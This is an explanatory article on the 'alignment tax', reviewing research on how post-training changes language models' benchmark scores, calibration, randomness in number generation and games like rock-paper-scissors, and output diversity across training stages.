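# Alignment tax: do language models' benchmark gains cost them unpredictability and originality?

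## Base models, aligned models and what "alignment tax" means

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, until it predicts that text well. The result is called a base model. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This second phase is called post-training, and researchers call the result an aligned model. "Aligned" here means only that the model has been through post-training; it may or may not be safe or have good values.

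An alignment tax is any loss of capability that alignment training causes. For most of its history, the term referred to lower scores on standard tests. Post-training usually raises those scores, but West and Potts (2025) found that aligned models did worse than base models at tasks such as picking a random number or writing an original poem. Some researchers see a real trade-off, in which the consistency that raises benchmark scores makes models more predictable elsewhere. Others blame particular training data and methods. A third view is that much of the lost variety was error, so losing it does no harm. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what post-training does to a model and what benchmarks can measure.

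### From base model to aligned model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, but it may equally produce more questions, because on the web questions often come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's aligned version of its base model GPT-3, and printed the two models' responses to the same prompts. One prompt defined the word "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request, like the next lines of a vocabulary worksheet. InstructGPT restated the definition and then gave a sentence about a newcomer to a city who stumbles on a job she loves. (The researchers chose this prompt as one of five from a set of fifteen, but they did not hand-pick the responses.)

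Several stages of training separate the two behaviours. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts to give those answers a high probability.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on comparisons between answers. The contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with those rankings. They then had the language model write answers, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards answers that scored well, with a penalty for straying far from the SFT version. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that drops the reward model and trains the language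 model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026, *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*).

The preferences need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In 125,000 of the pairs, the answer from a large model counts as preferred and the answer from a much smaller model as rejected. The model being trained seems to learn from the contrast between the two answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO on such pairs raised scores, while further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the score on every evaluation.

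Many recent training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), whose researchers reran the training commands for the older OLMo 2, details how this stage works for that model. The model responds to mathematics problems and to instructions with checkable constraints, and a verifier scores each response, giving zero to any that doesn't end properly.

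Ai2 publishes its models after each training stage, so outsiders can see which stage introduces a change. Comparing a base model with the aligned model built from it (a matched pair) is still awkward, because the base model may not answer at all. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore gave the base models three worked examples before each question, once with the examples' lists and bold type and once with that formatting removed. Any such comparison is between a base model with examples and an aligned model without them, and the choice of examples can affect the result.

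### Sampling, temperature and total variation distance

To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

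At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

Suppose a model playing rock-paper-scissors gives rock a probability of 0.5, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.2. Against an opponent who studies past moves, the safe strategy is to play each a third of the time. The last column below shows how far the model is from that at each temperature.

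| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The measure in that column is total variation distance, the share of probability that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

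$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

At temperature 1, rock has 0.17 too much probability, and moving that amount to paper and scissors would make the split even. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. When researchers cannot read the probabilities directly, they estimate them by asking the same question many times, and chance adds some distance. Thirty throws from a player who chooses each move with equal probability would typically be about 0.1 away from even.

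Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's text more varied but can also make it worse. For the serendipity example, Ouyang and colleagues sampled InstructGPT at temperature 1 but GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 performed poorly at high temperatures. So some of the extra variety in a base model's answers at temperature 1 may be bad text.

### What standard benchmarks have in common

Most standard benchmarks consist of questions with one right answer, and a model scores well by giving that answer every time. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with numerical solutions. In HumanEval, a programming test, many different programs can pass the checks, but a model that writes the same correct program on every attempt loses no points.

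The usual test settings make variety even harder to see. Ouyang and colleagues generated all their benchmark answers at temperature 0, which is common practice. On a four-option question, one model might give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.2, while another gives the right answer 0.99. At temperature 0, both get full marks. At temperature 1, the first is right 40% of the time and the second 99%. Narrowing a distribution around a correct answer therefore either leaves the benchmark score unchanged or raises it, whereas in rock-paper-scissors narrowing makes a player easier to predict and beat.

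### The history of the term

The early work on alignment taxes asked whether aligned models did worse on tests of this kind. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) raised the concern that alignment might impose a "tax" that left aligned models weaker than raw ones. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested this with hardly any training. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each task and compared scores with and without them. On two programming tests, the conversations lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On Lambada, a word-prediction test, they found a small tax at every size, though changing the format of the questions affected scores far more.

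Ouyang and colleagues found a larger tax after real post-training. After RLHF, the contractors liked the model's answers much more, but its scores on several public language tests fell. The researchers then tried training the model on human preferences and on predicting ordinary text from its original training data at the same time. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter model with worked examples in the prompt.

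| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning over passages) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture repaired much, but not all, of the damage without making the answers less popular with the contractors. When prompts contained no worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and the mixture raised it only to 15.23. The alternative, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, failed on a smaller model even at a hundred times the usual strength. Ouyang and colleagues cared about the tax because an alignment method that worsens performance gives people an incentive to use unaligned models.

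A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported evidence that the tax could be negative. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they applied RLHF to Anthropic models of many sizes. It made the small models worse, a loss the researchers called a severe tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than their base versions when tested without worked examples in the prompt, which the researchers called an "alignment bonus". With worked examples, the large models did only about as well as their base versions. This suggests that part of the bonus came from making existing knowledge easier to reach. The programming results also suggest this. RLHF helped the largest code model, but giving the model a good prompt without RLHF helped slightly more. Bai and colleagues cautioned that they had collected their feedback on 52-billion-parameter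 models, which may have favoured the large ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found almost no alignment tax in average exam scores. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Some individual scores changed much more. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Post-training also made GPT-4's calibration worse, which the exam average doesn't measure. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right, and the base model came close to that standard.

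### Losses on benchmarks in 2026

These findings concern models that developers replaced long ago, and three of the four come from before ChatGPT, but alignment training can still lower benchmark scores. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 44,000 comparisons of helpful and less helpful answers. Its alignment score, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher probability, rose from 61.64 to 65.40, while its average over five benchmarks fell from 76.86 to 71.51.

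| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.78 | 66.22 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.55 | 70.68 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 83.62 | 81.57 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.46 | 62.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.91 | 76.27 |

Instruction following and mathematics account for most of the drop. The decline on HumanEval amounts to only six of its 164 problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell less under the same treatment, from 81.52 to 79.21.

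The 5.35-point loss that Kim and colleagues measured came from one more round of post-training, not from turning a base model into an aligned one, since both models had already been post-trained. The comparisons were also ones Bai and colleagues had released in 2022, with answers from much older models. Most of the loss came with little improvement in alignment. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on a random 5% of the data, the benchmark loss shrank to 2.09 points and the alignment score still rose by 3.16. Choosing the 5% carefully, mainly by avoiding pairs whose answers differed greatly in length or in the probability the model already gave them, cut the loss to 0.86 and raised the alignment score by 4.61, more than the full dataset had.

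An average can also hide a large loss on one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) fixed the analysis plan in advance, then trained one 4-billion-parameter model eight times with a form of DPO and tested it on three tasks about company filings. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting details, 3.52 points on writing structured commands, and 30 points on a task that required only a label, chosen from five. Most of the preference data had rewarded long analytical answers, which may be why the task with the shortest answers suffered most, but Yuan did not test that explanation. Yuan also found that strict scoring made extraction accuracy appear to collapse to 62% partway through training, when it was 99% if "Item 1" and "1" were counted as the same answer.

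Whether alignment training brings a bonus still depends on the starting point. Sivapiran and Uddin applied two preference methods to five code models. Instruction-tuned models improved in only 51% of the tests of whether code works. Base models gained more, but they started lower and generally stayed behind the tuned ones. Alignment training can also begin earlier, while the base model is being trained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to base models' training text. On questions related to those documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, while average scores across seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points.

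*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for a separate subject, the side effects that training a model on one value has on its other values.

### Losses that benchmarks do not record

Every figure in the last section measures a loss in benchmark scores. Post-training can also weaken an ability that benchmarks do not test, and scores may then hold steady or rise. GPT-4's calibration is an example, since the exams were scored only on correct answers, regardless of the probabilities the model assigned to them.

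The early papers contain some evidence of a change closer to the one West and Potts describe. Bai and colleagues remarked that models tuned by reinforcement learning typically have much narrower output distributions, but they treated this as a difficulty for running evaluations, not as a tax. Ouyang and colleagues measured something similar while testing for gender bias. They gave their models pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun and computed the entropy of the choice, which is 1 bit when a model is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. The entropy was 0.735 for GPT-3, 0.503 after SFT, 0.618 after RLHF, and 0.737 when the researchers mixed in the original text. The remedy for the benchmark losses therefore also restored the spread in this test, though a forced choice between two sentences is very different from the variety of a model's free answers.

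The two kinds of loss may not move together. A developer can select training data until the benchmark average recovers, as Kim and colleagues did, but that average doesn't show whether the model can still play rock-paper-scissors. Testing that requires tasks on which giving the same answer every time counts as failure.

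## The view that benchmark gains cost unpredictability

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base models with their aligned versions on tasks of this kind: generating random numbers, playing two games against a program that exploits predictable players, and writing poems for a small contest. The base models did best on most of these tests, while the aligned models scored higher on a public leaderboard of standard benchmarks. This is the main evidence for the view that models lose unpredictability in exchange for benchmark gains.

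All ten models in the study derive from Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. At each size, West and Potts tested the base model, Meta's own aligned version (Llama-Instruct) and three models from Ai2's Tulu project. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Tulu models were trained in sequence. SFT turned the base model into Tulu-SFT, DPO turned Tulu-SFT into Tulu-DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turned Tulu-DPO into the finished model, which West and Potts call Tulu-Full. Comparing the three in order shows roughly what each stage changed.

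These were strong recipes by the standards of their time. On a set of tests that Lambert and colleagues assembled, the finished 70-billion-parameter Tulu model averaged 76.2, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 75.3 and Llama-Instruct 74.1. Scores also rose from stage to stage. A 405-billion-parameter Tulu model, which West and Potts did not test, averaged 76.3 after SFT, 79.0 after DPO and 80.0 after reinforcement learning, excluding safety tests. So poor post-training is not an obvious explanation for whatever these models lost.

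The models of each size share a base model, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the gaps between them. But the study varies only the recipe and the size, so a quirk of Llama 3.1 could affect all ten models.

### Drawing random numbers

In the simplest test, West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. An even spread would have produced each number about 136 times, and the base models came fairly close to that. The aligned models gave 7 far too often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have enlarged an existing bias. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number.

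West and Potts measured unevenness with the chi-squared statistic, which compares how often each number came up (*O*) with how often it should have (*E*):

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E)^2}{E}$$

With eleven possible numbers, truly random draws give a value of about 10 on average, and larger values mean a less even spread. The base models' draws were clearly less even than random ones. The aligned models' values were roughly ten times the base models' or more, and Tulu-SFT had the lowest value among them.

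One result fits poorly with putting all the blame on alignment. Every 70-billion-parameter model drew single numbers less evenly than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, and this was true of the base models as well. Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, so here some unpredictability disappeared without any post-training. (West and Potts ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision to fit their hardware, so size was not quite the only difference.)

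The 8-billion-parameter aligned models still produced less even numbers than the base model when West and Potts raised the temperature to offset any narrowing of their distributions. They tried temperatures from 1 to 3 and, for each aligned model, kept the lowest one at which the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. They attribute the remaining unevenness to much of the added randomness going to tokens that are not valid answers. Suppose a model is 100 times as likely to answer 7 as 2. At temperature 2 it is still 10 times as likely, and at temperature 3 nearly 5 times, while thousands of irrelevant tokens have also gained probability. The entropy includes those tokens, so it can match the base model's while 7 is still much more likely than the other valid answers.

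The test shows that total entropy alone does not explain the base model's advantage. It does not rule out that some temperature would work. At a high enough setting, all tokens become almost equally likely, and a user could keep sampling and discard everything that is not a number.

### Sequences of ten numbers

The results were less one-sided when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in a single answer. The table gives the chi-squared values for how often each number appeared across all the sequences.

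| Size | Base | Tulu-SFT | Tulu-DPO | Tulu-Full | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| 70 billion | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |

The smaller base model was far more even than its aligned versions. But at 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models were more even than the base model, and the finished one was the best of the five. Every aligned model improved with size, while the base model got worse.

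But a model can produce even frequencies without choosing randomly. It could write the numbers 0 to 10 in shuffled order, leave one out, and score about 1, which is much more even than chance. West and Potts therefore counted repeats. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The most common number of repeats was three for both base models, as in a truly random sample, and zero for every aligned model.

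People also avoid repeats when they try to write random sequences. The habit spreads the numbers out, which probably explains part of the larger Tulu models' good scores, but it also makes the next number easier to guess. In Llama-Instruct, Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full, the probability of each number also depended strongly on its position in the sequence, much more than in the base model and Tulu-SFT. Whether the aligned models did worse therefore depends on what the numbers are for. The finished Tulu model's list might suit someone who wants ten well-spread test values, but it would not suit someone who needs to keep an opponent guessing.

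### Why some games require randomness

A mixed strategy chooses moves by probability. The even split that keeps a rock-paper-scissors player safe is a mixed strategy if each move is also independent of earlier ones. It is the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that if both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) explains that a player who chooses moves with the right probabilities has the same expected result whatever the opponent does.

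The table shows how the earlier model, which gives rock a probability of 0.5, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.2, does against each move an opponent could make. The net result is the model's chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

| Opponent plays | Model wins | Tie | Model loses | Model's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Paper | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Scissors | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

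An opponent who knows these probabilities will play paper, and over 100 rounds the model will lose, on average, 30 more than it wins. If the model played each move a third of the time, every net result in the last column would be zero.

West and Potts's opponent was a program that estimated the model's move probabilities before each round and played whatever beat the most likely move. They call it greedy because it tries to win the current round and does not plan further ahead. A stronger opponent is possible even within one round. If the probabilities were 0.40 for rock, 0.21 for paper and 0.39 for scissors, the greedy program would play paper and gain almost nothing on average, because it would lose to scissors nearly as often as it beat rock. Playing rock would do much better. The scores below may therefore understate how exploitable the models are.

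### Results against the greedy adversary

Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The prompt listed the game's earlier rounds, and West and Potts sampled at temperature 1. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the model chooses a hiding place and the program searches the most likely one. All the scores in the table are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. With seven hiding places, even a perfect hider is caught in one round out of seven on average, so the ideal net score in hide-and-seek is 71.4.

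| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8 billion | Rock-paper-scissors, 70 billion | Hide-and-seek, 8 billion | Hide-and-seek, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

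The base model has the best score in every column. At the larger size, it escaped the seeker in 75.5% of rounds, while Llama-Instruct escaped in 31.0%. The base models were still far from ideal. A one-line computer program could do better at rock-paper-scissors than the larger one, which lost 49.4% of its rounds when a perfect player would lose a third.

The Tulu rows show that no single training stage caused the loss. In hide-and-seek, SFT caused the largest drop, 52.0 points for the smaller model and 44.8 for the larger. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT lowered scores only slightly, and DPO lowered them the most. The final reinforcement learning stage never moved a score by more than about 5 points. Size also had no consistent effect on the aligned models. The Tulu models improved with size in both games, while Llama-Instruct got worse.

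West and Potts looked at the probability that each model gave its most likely move in each round of rock-paper-scissors, to see why the aligned models lost so often. For the base models, this probability was usually near 0.5 and never very high. It was higher in some rounds for the aligned models, and the larger Llama-Instruct was at times almost certain to play one move. The aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models were about equally predictable after a win and a loss, and slightly less predictable after a tie.

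West and Potts compare this with people, who often become more confident after a good result. But earlier studies of human players had found that they switch moves after a loss more reliably than they repeat a move after a win. Forder and Dyson (2016), in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, found that decisions after a loss were also faster and less flexible. People may therefore be most predictable after losing, which is the opposite of what West and Potts found in aligned models. An aligned model that loses to this adversary is also failing at something most people would fail at. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reports that people are poor at random play in general, and *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* reports that they tend to overplay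 rock.

### Weak points in the design

The prompts differed between models. West and Potts worded some instructions slightly differently for the base models, which may not respond to a direct command. Llama-Instruct also received a line describing it as an expert at following human instructions. These differences may explain part of the gaps.

The adversary program also had only an estimate of the model's move probabilities. It added up the probabilities of the first tokens that could begin each move, whereas West and Potts took the model's actual move from the text it went on to write. If a model often opened with other words, the estimate could be wrong. The program would then play the wrong counter, making the model look harder to exploit than it was. This error might favor base models, because they write less regular text.

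The rock-paper-scissors figures suggest that it did not inflate the base models' results much. The adversary always counters the most likely move, so if the estimates are accurate, a model should lose about as often as it plays that move. The base models' most likely move usually had a probability near 0.5, and they lost 47.9% and 49.4% of their rounds. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain the 89-point gap between the larger base model and Llama-Instruct in hide-and-seek. The smallest gaps are less reliable, such as the 3.8 points between the smaller base model and Tulu-SFT in rock-paper-scissors.

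### Mixed strategies in newer models

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six of them, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, the prompt told the model to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as one quarter and three quarters. This required only a random choice, not strategy. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions, compared with about 166 expected if it had followed the instructions.

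The average error of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points when it reasoned before answering. When Foster showed the models their own earlier choices and asked for an even split, five of the six switched letters from one decision to the next 80 to 99% of the time. All 48 of the ten-choice sequences from Google's Gemma 4 contained exactly five of each letter, though only about a quarter of random sequences would. West and Potts found a similar avoidance of repeats in number sequences.

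Foster also had the models play matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Foster raised one of the matching player's prizes. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent's prizes have not changed and an even split leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. When the prize was eight times the basic amount, the models chose the option that could win it in at least 95% of decisions. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people did the same. In many of the replies Foster sampled, the models calculated the correct probabilities but then argued for a single option.

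Giving the models a random number generator solved most of the problem of following stated probabilities. Their average errors fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. In the game, the generator helped only the models that used it well. Haiku and Luna drew random numbers in most decisions, and Foster found no reliable way for an opponent to exploit either model. Gemma 4 drew one in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal, and it remained exploitable.

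Foster's results show that higher benchmark scores have not removed the weakness, but they cannot show that post-training caused it, because Foster tested no base models. Foster also found that the order of options in the prompt could strongly affect the choice, which makes the concern about West and Potts's differing prompts somewhat more plausible.

### What kind of trade-off

West and Potts conclude that popular alignment methods weaken a range of abilities that base models have. They do not regard every loss as bad. A model that is poor at mixed strategies may be safer, because such strategies are useful mainly in competitive and sometimes deceptive situations. They describe an "effective" trade-off between benchmark performance and unpredictability but leave open whether it is inherent.

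The word "trade-off" can describe three things: an association, in which models with higher benchmark scores tend to be more predictable; a common cause, in which the same post-training raises benchmark scores and makes a model more predictable; or a limit that applies to every training method. West and Potts's comparisons within one line of models are good evidence of a common cause for Llama 3.1, at least in single draws and the two games. Their leaderboard comparison shows an association, but it covers only ten closely related models and a handful of tasks. Neither result establishes a limit, because a different training recipe might raise benchmark scores without making a model more predictable.

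### The argument that acting limits prediction

In an earlier paper, *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), including West, argue that such a limit exists. They distinguish a world model, which gives accurate probabilities for any text that might come next, from an agent model, which writes text to achieve a goal. A base model is a world model of text. They argue that turning it into a good agent makes it a worse world model, and that some of this loss is unavoidable.

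Li and colleagues first measured the loss using perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of 8 is like guessing among eight. They compared Llama 2 and an early OLMo model with versions that had been through RLHF, using nine collections of text that included web pages, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with AI assistants. The aligned models had higher perplexity on all nine, even on the assistant conversations, which resemble the text they learned to write. Their perplexity was still higher after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection.

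Post-training could raise perplexity just by exaggerating a model's probabilities, without changing how it ranks the possible words. To check, Li and colleagues used a guessing game that counts how many wrong words a model ranks above the right one, regardless of the size of the probabilities. They took the test passages from Lambada, which Askell and colleagues had also used.

| Llama 2 model | Words exactly right | Average guesses |
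|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, base | 68.41% | 7.62 |
| 7 billion, after RLHF | 56.70% | 9.99 |
| 70 billion, base | 67.60% | 6.18 |
| 70 billion, after RLHF | 66.47% | 8.64 |

Post-training also changed how the model ranked candidate words. At the larger size, the aligned model got almost as many words exactly right but needed more guesses on average, so most of the damage was to its ranking of the less obvious candidates.

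The aligned models were much better at predicting their own text. They gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues traced this to repeated phrases. They collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of an aligned model's answers to the same prompt. When asked to compare two programming languages, an aligned model would use several of the same phrases in the same order nearly every time, with varied text between them. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that they work like an outline. The base models showed no such structure, even when sampling settings made their overall variety of short phrases similar to that of the aligned models.

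### Whether the limit is real

Li and colleagues begin their case for a limit with how errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of sending an answer off course, a 100-token answer stays on course 37% of the time and a 300-token answer only 5%. A base model has learned to reproduce the variety of human writing, so it sometimes picks an odd token and continues from it. A model that has to write long, coherent answers benefits from keeping to text it can reliably continue.

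They put the point about planning in terms of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for an agent that chooses well from then on:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

Here *s* is the current situation, such as the text so far, and *R* is the immediate reward for taking action *a*. *P* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Planning is pointless if the next situation is equally random whatever the agent does. An agent that can choose its next situation exactly does at least as well as one whose choices have random results. Li and colleagues compare the base model at the start of RLHF to a very random environment. Training then favours stretches of text that have led to high rewards before, because exploring other text is risky.

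This plausibly explains why training for long answers makes them more alike, but it is a weaker argument that an agent must be predictable. The equation assumes that the agent's environment does not adapt to its habits, in which case some fixed rule is always at least as good as a random one. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors does adapt, so the best strategy includes randomness. Training a model to win such games would reward it for randomizing its moves, even if its essays were predictable.

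Li and colleagues also make their claim about models of fixed capacity, where representing every possible text and planning one good answer compete for the same parameters. They do not measure how strongly the two compete. They studied only RLHF, on a few model families, and did not repeat the training with different random starting points. To get both abilities, they suggest a system that uses a world model for prediction and an agent model for action.

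### Predicting what people will do

A much larger study supports part of the argument and complicates the rest. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 matched pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. They gave each model the history of a game and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. The base model's probabilities tracked people's actual decisions more closely in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons.

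Shapira and colleagues dealt with the prompt problem more thoroughly than West and Potts had. Base models still won five times as often as aligned ones when both models in a pair received identical plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the conversation format designed for the aligned model.

The aligned models predicted better in some settings, however. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, they beat the base models by 61 comparisons to 32, but the base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round on. Aligned models also won by 57 to 14 on games that people played only once, and by 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries.

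Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. In the one-off games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, and people's behaviour was also fairly close to it. In longer games people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and the base models predicted this better. A general loss of predictive ability would have made the aligned models worse in both settings. They did well in the one-off games, which suggests that post-training changed which behaviour they predict. This is a narrower loss than the one Li and colleagues describe. The study also measures how well models forecast other players' moves, and a model that forecasts well could still choose its own moves predictably.

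## The view that training data and recipes cause the loss

In West and Potts's tests, SFT did the most damage in hide-and-seek, while DPO did the most in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers conclude that the loss depends on whose answers a developer trains on, which methods the developer uses and for how long, rather than on alignment as such. If they are right, a better recipe could keep the benchmark gains and lose much less variety.

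The most detailed evidence comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which compared three ways of post-training the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The paper measured output diversity, meaning how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt many times. None of its 15 tasks calls for a random choice or a mixed strategy, so the results are only indirect evidence about the games.

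### Three training lines from one base model

The study covers a base model and 12 models that Ai2 made from it. Three of these form the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the SFT stage, Ai2 trained this line to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ai2 then used DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

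The Instruct models go through the same three stages but answer directly. Their SFT data contained about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models, with the reasoning removed. Ai2 started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and trained it again on the new data.

Ai2 trained the other six models, called RL-Zero, without SFT or DPO. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

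Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. The tasks included summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and answering questions on contested topics. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers.

To measure semantic diversity, they used a program that turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then took the average distance between all pairs of answers:

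$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here *K* is the number of answers, *e* is an answer's embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. A score of 0 means all the answers have essentially the same meaning, and a score near 1 means they have little in common.

Measures of diversity based on meaning and on wording can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, meaning the stories became more similar. Their language became more varied over the same training, as a measure of how rarely the answers reuse words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

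The study ran all models at temperature 0.6, although Ai2 recommends 1.0 for the base model. The base model's answers were somewhat more diverse at the recommended settings, so the study slightly understates the losses in diversity.

### Losses at each stage

The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

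| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

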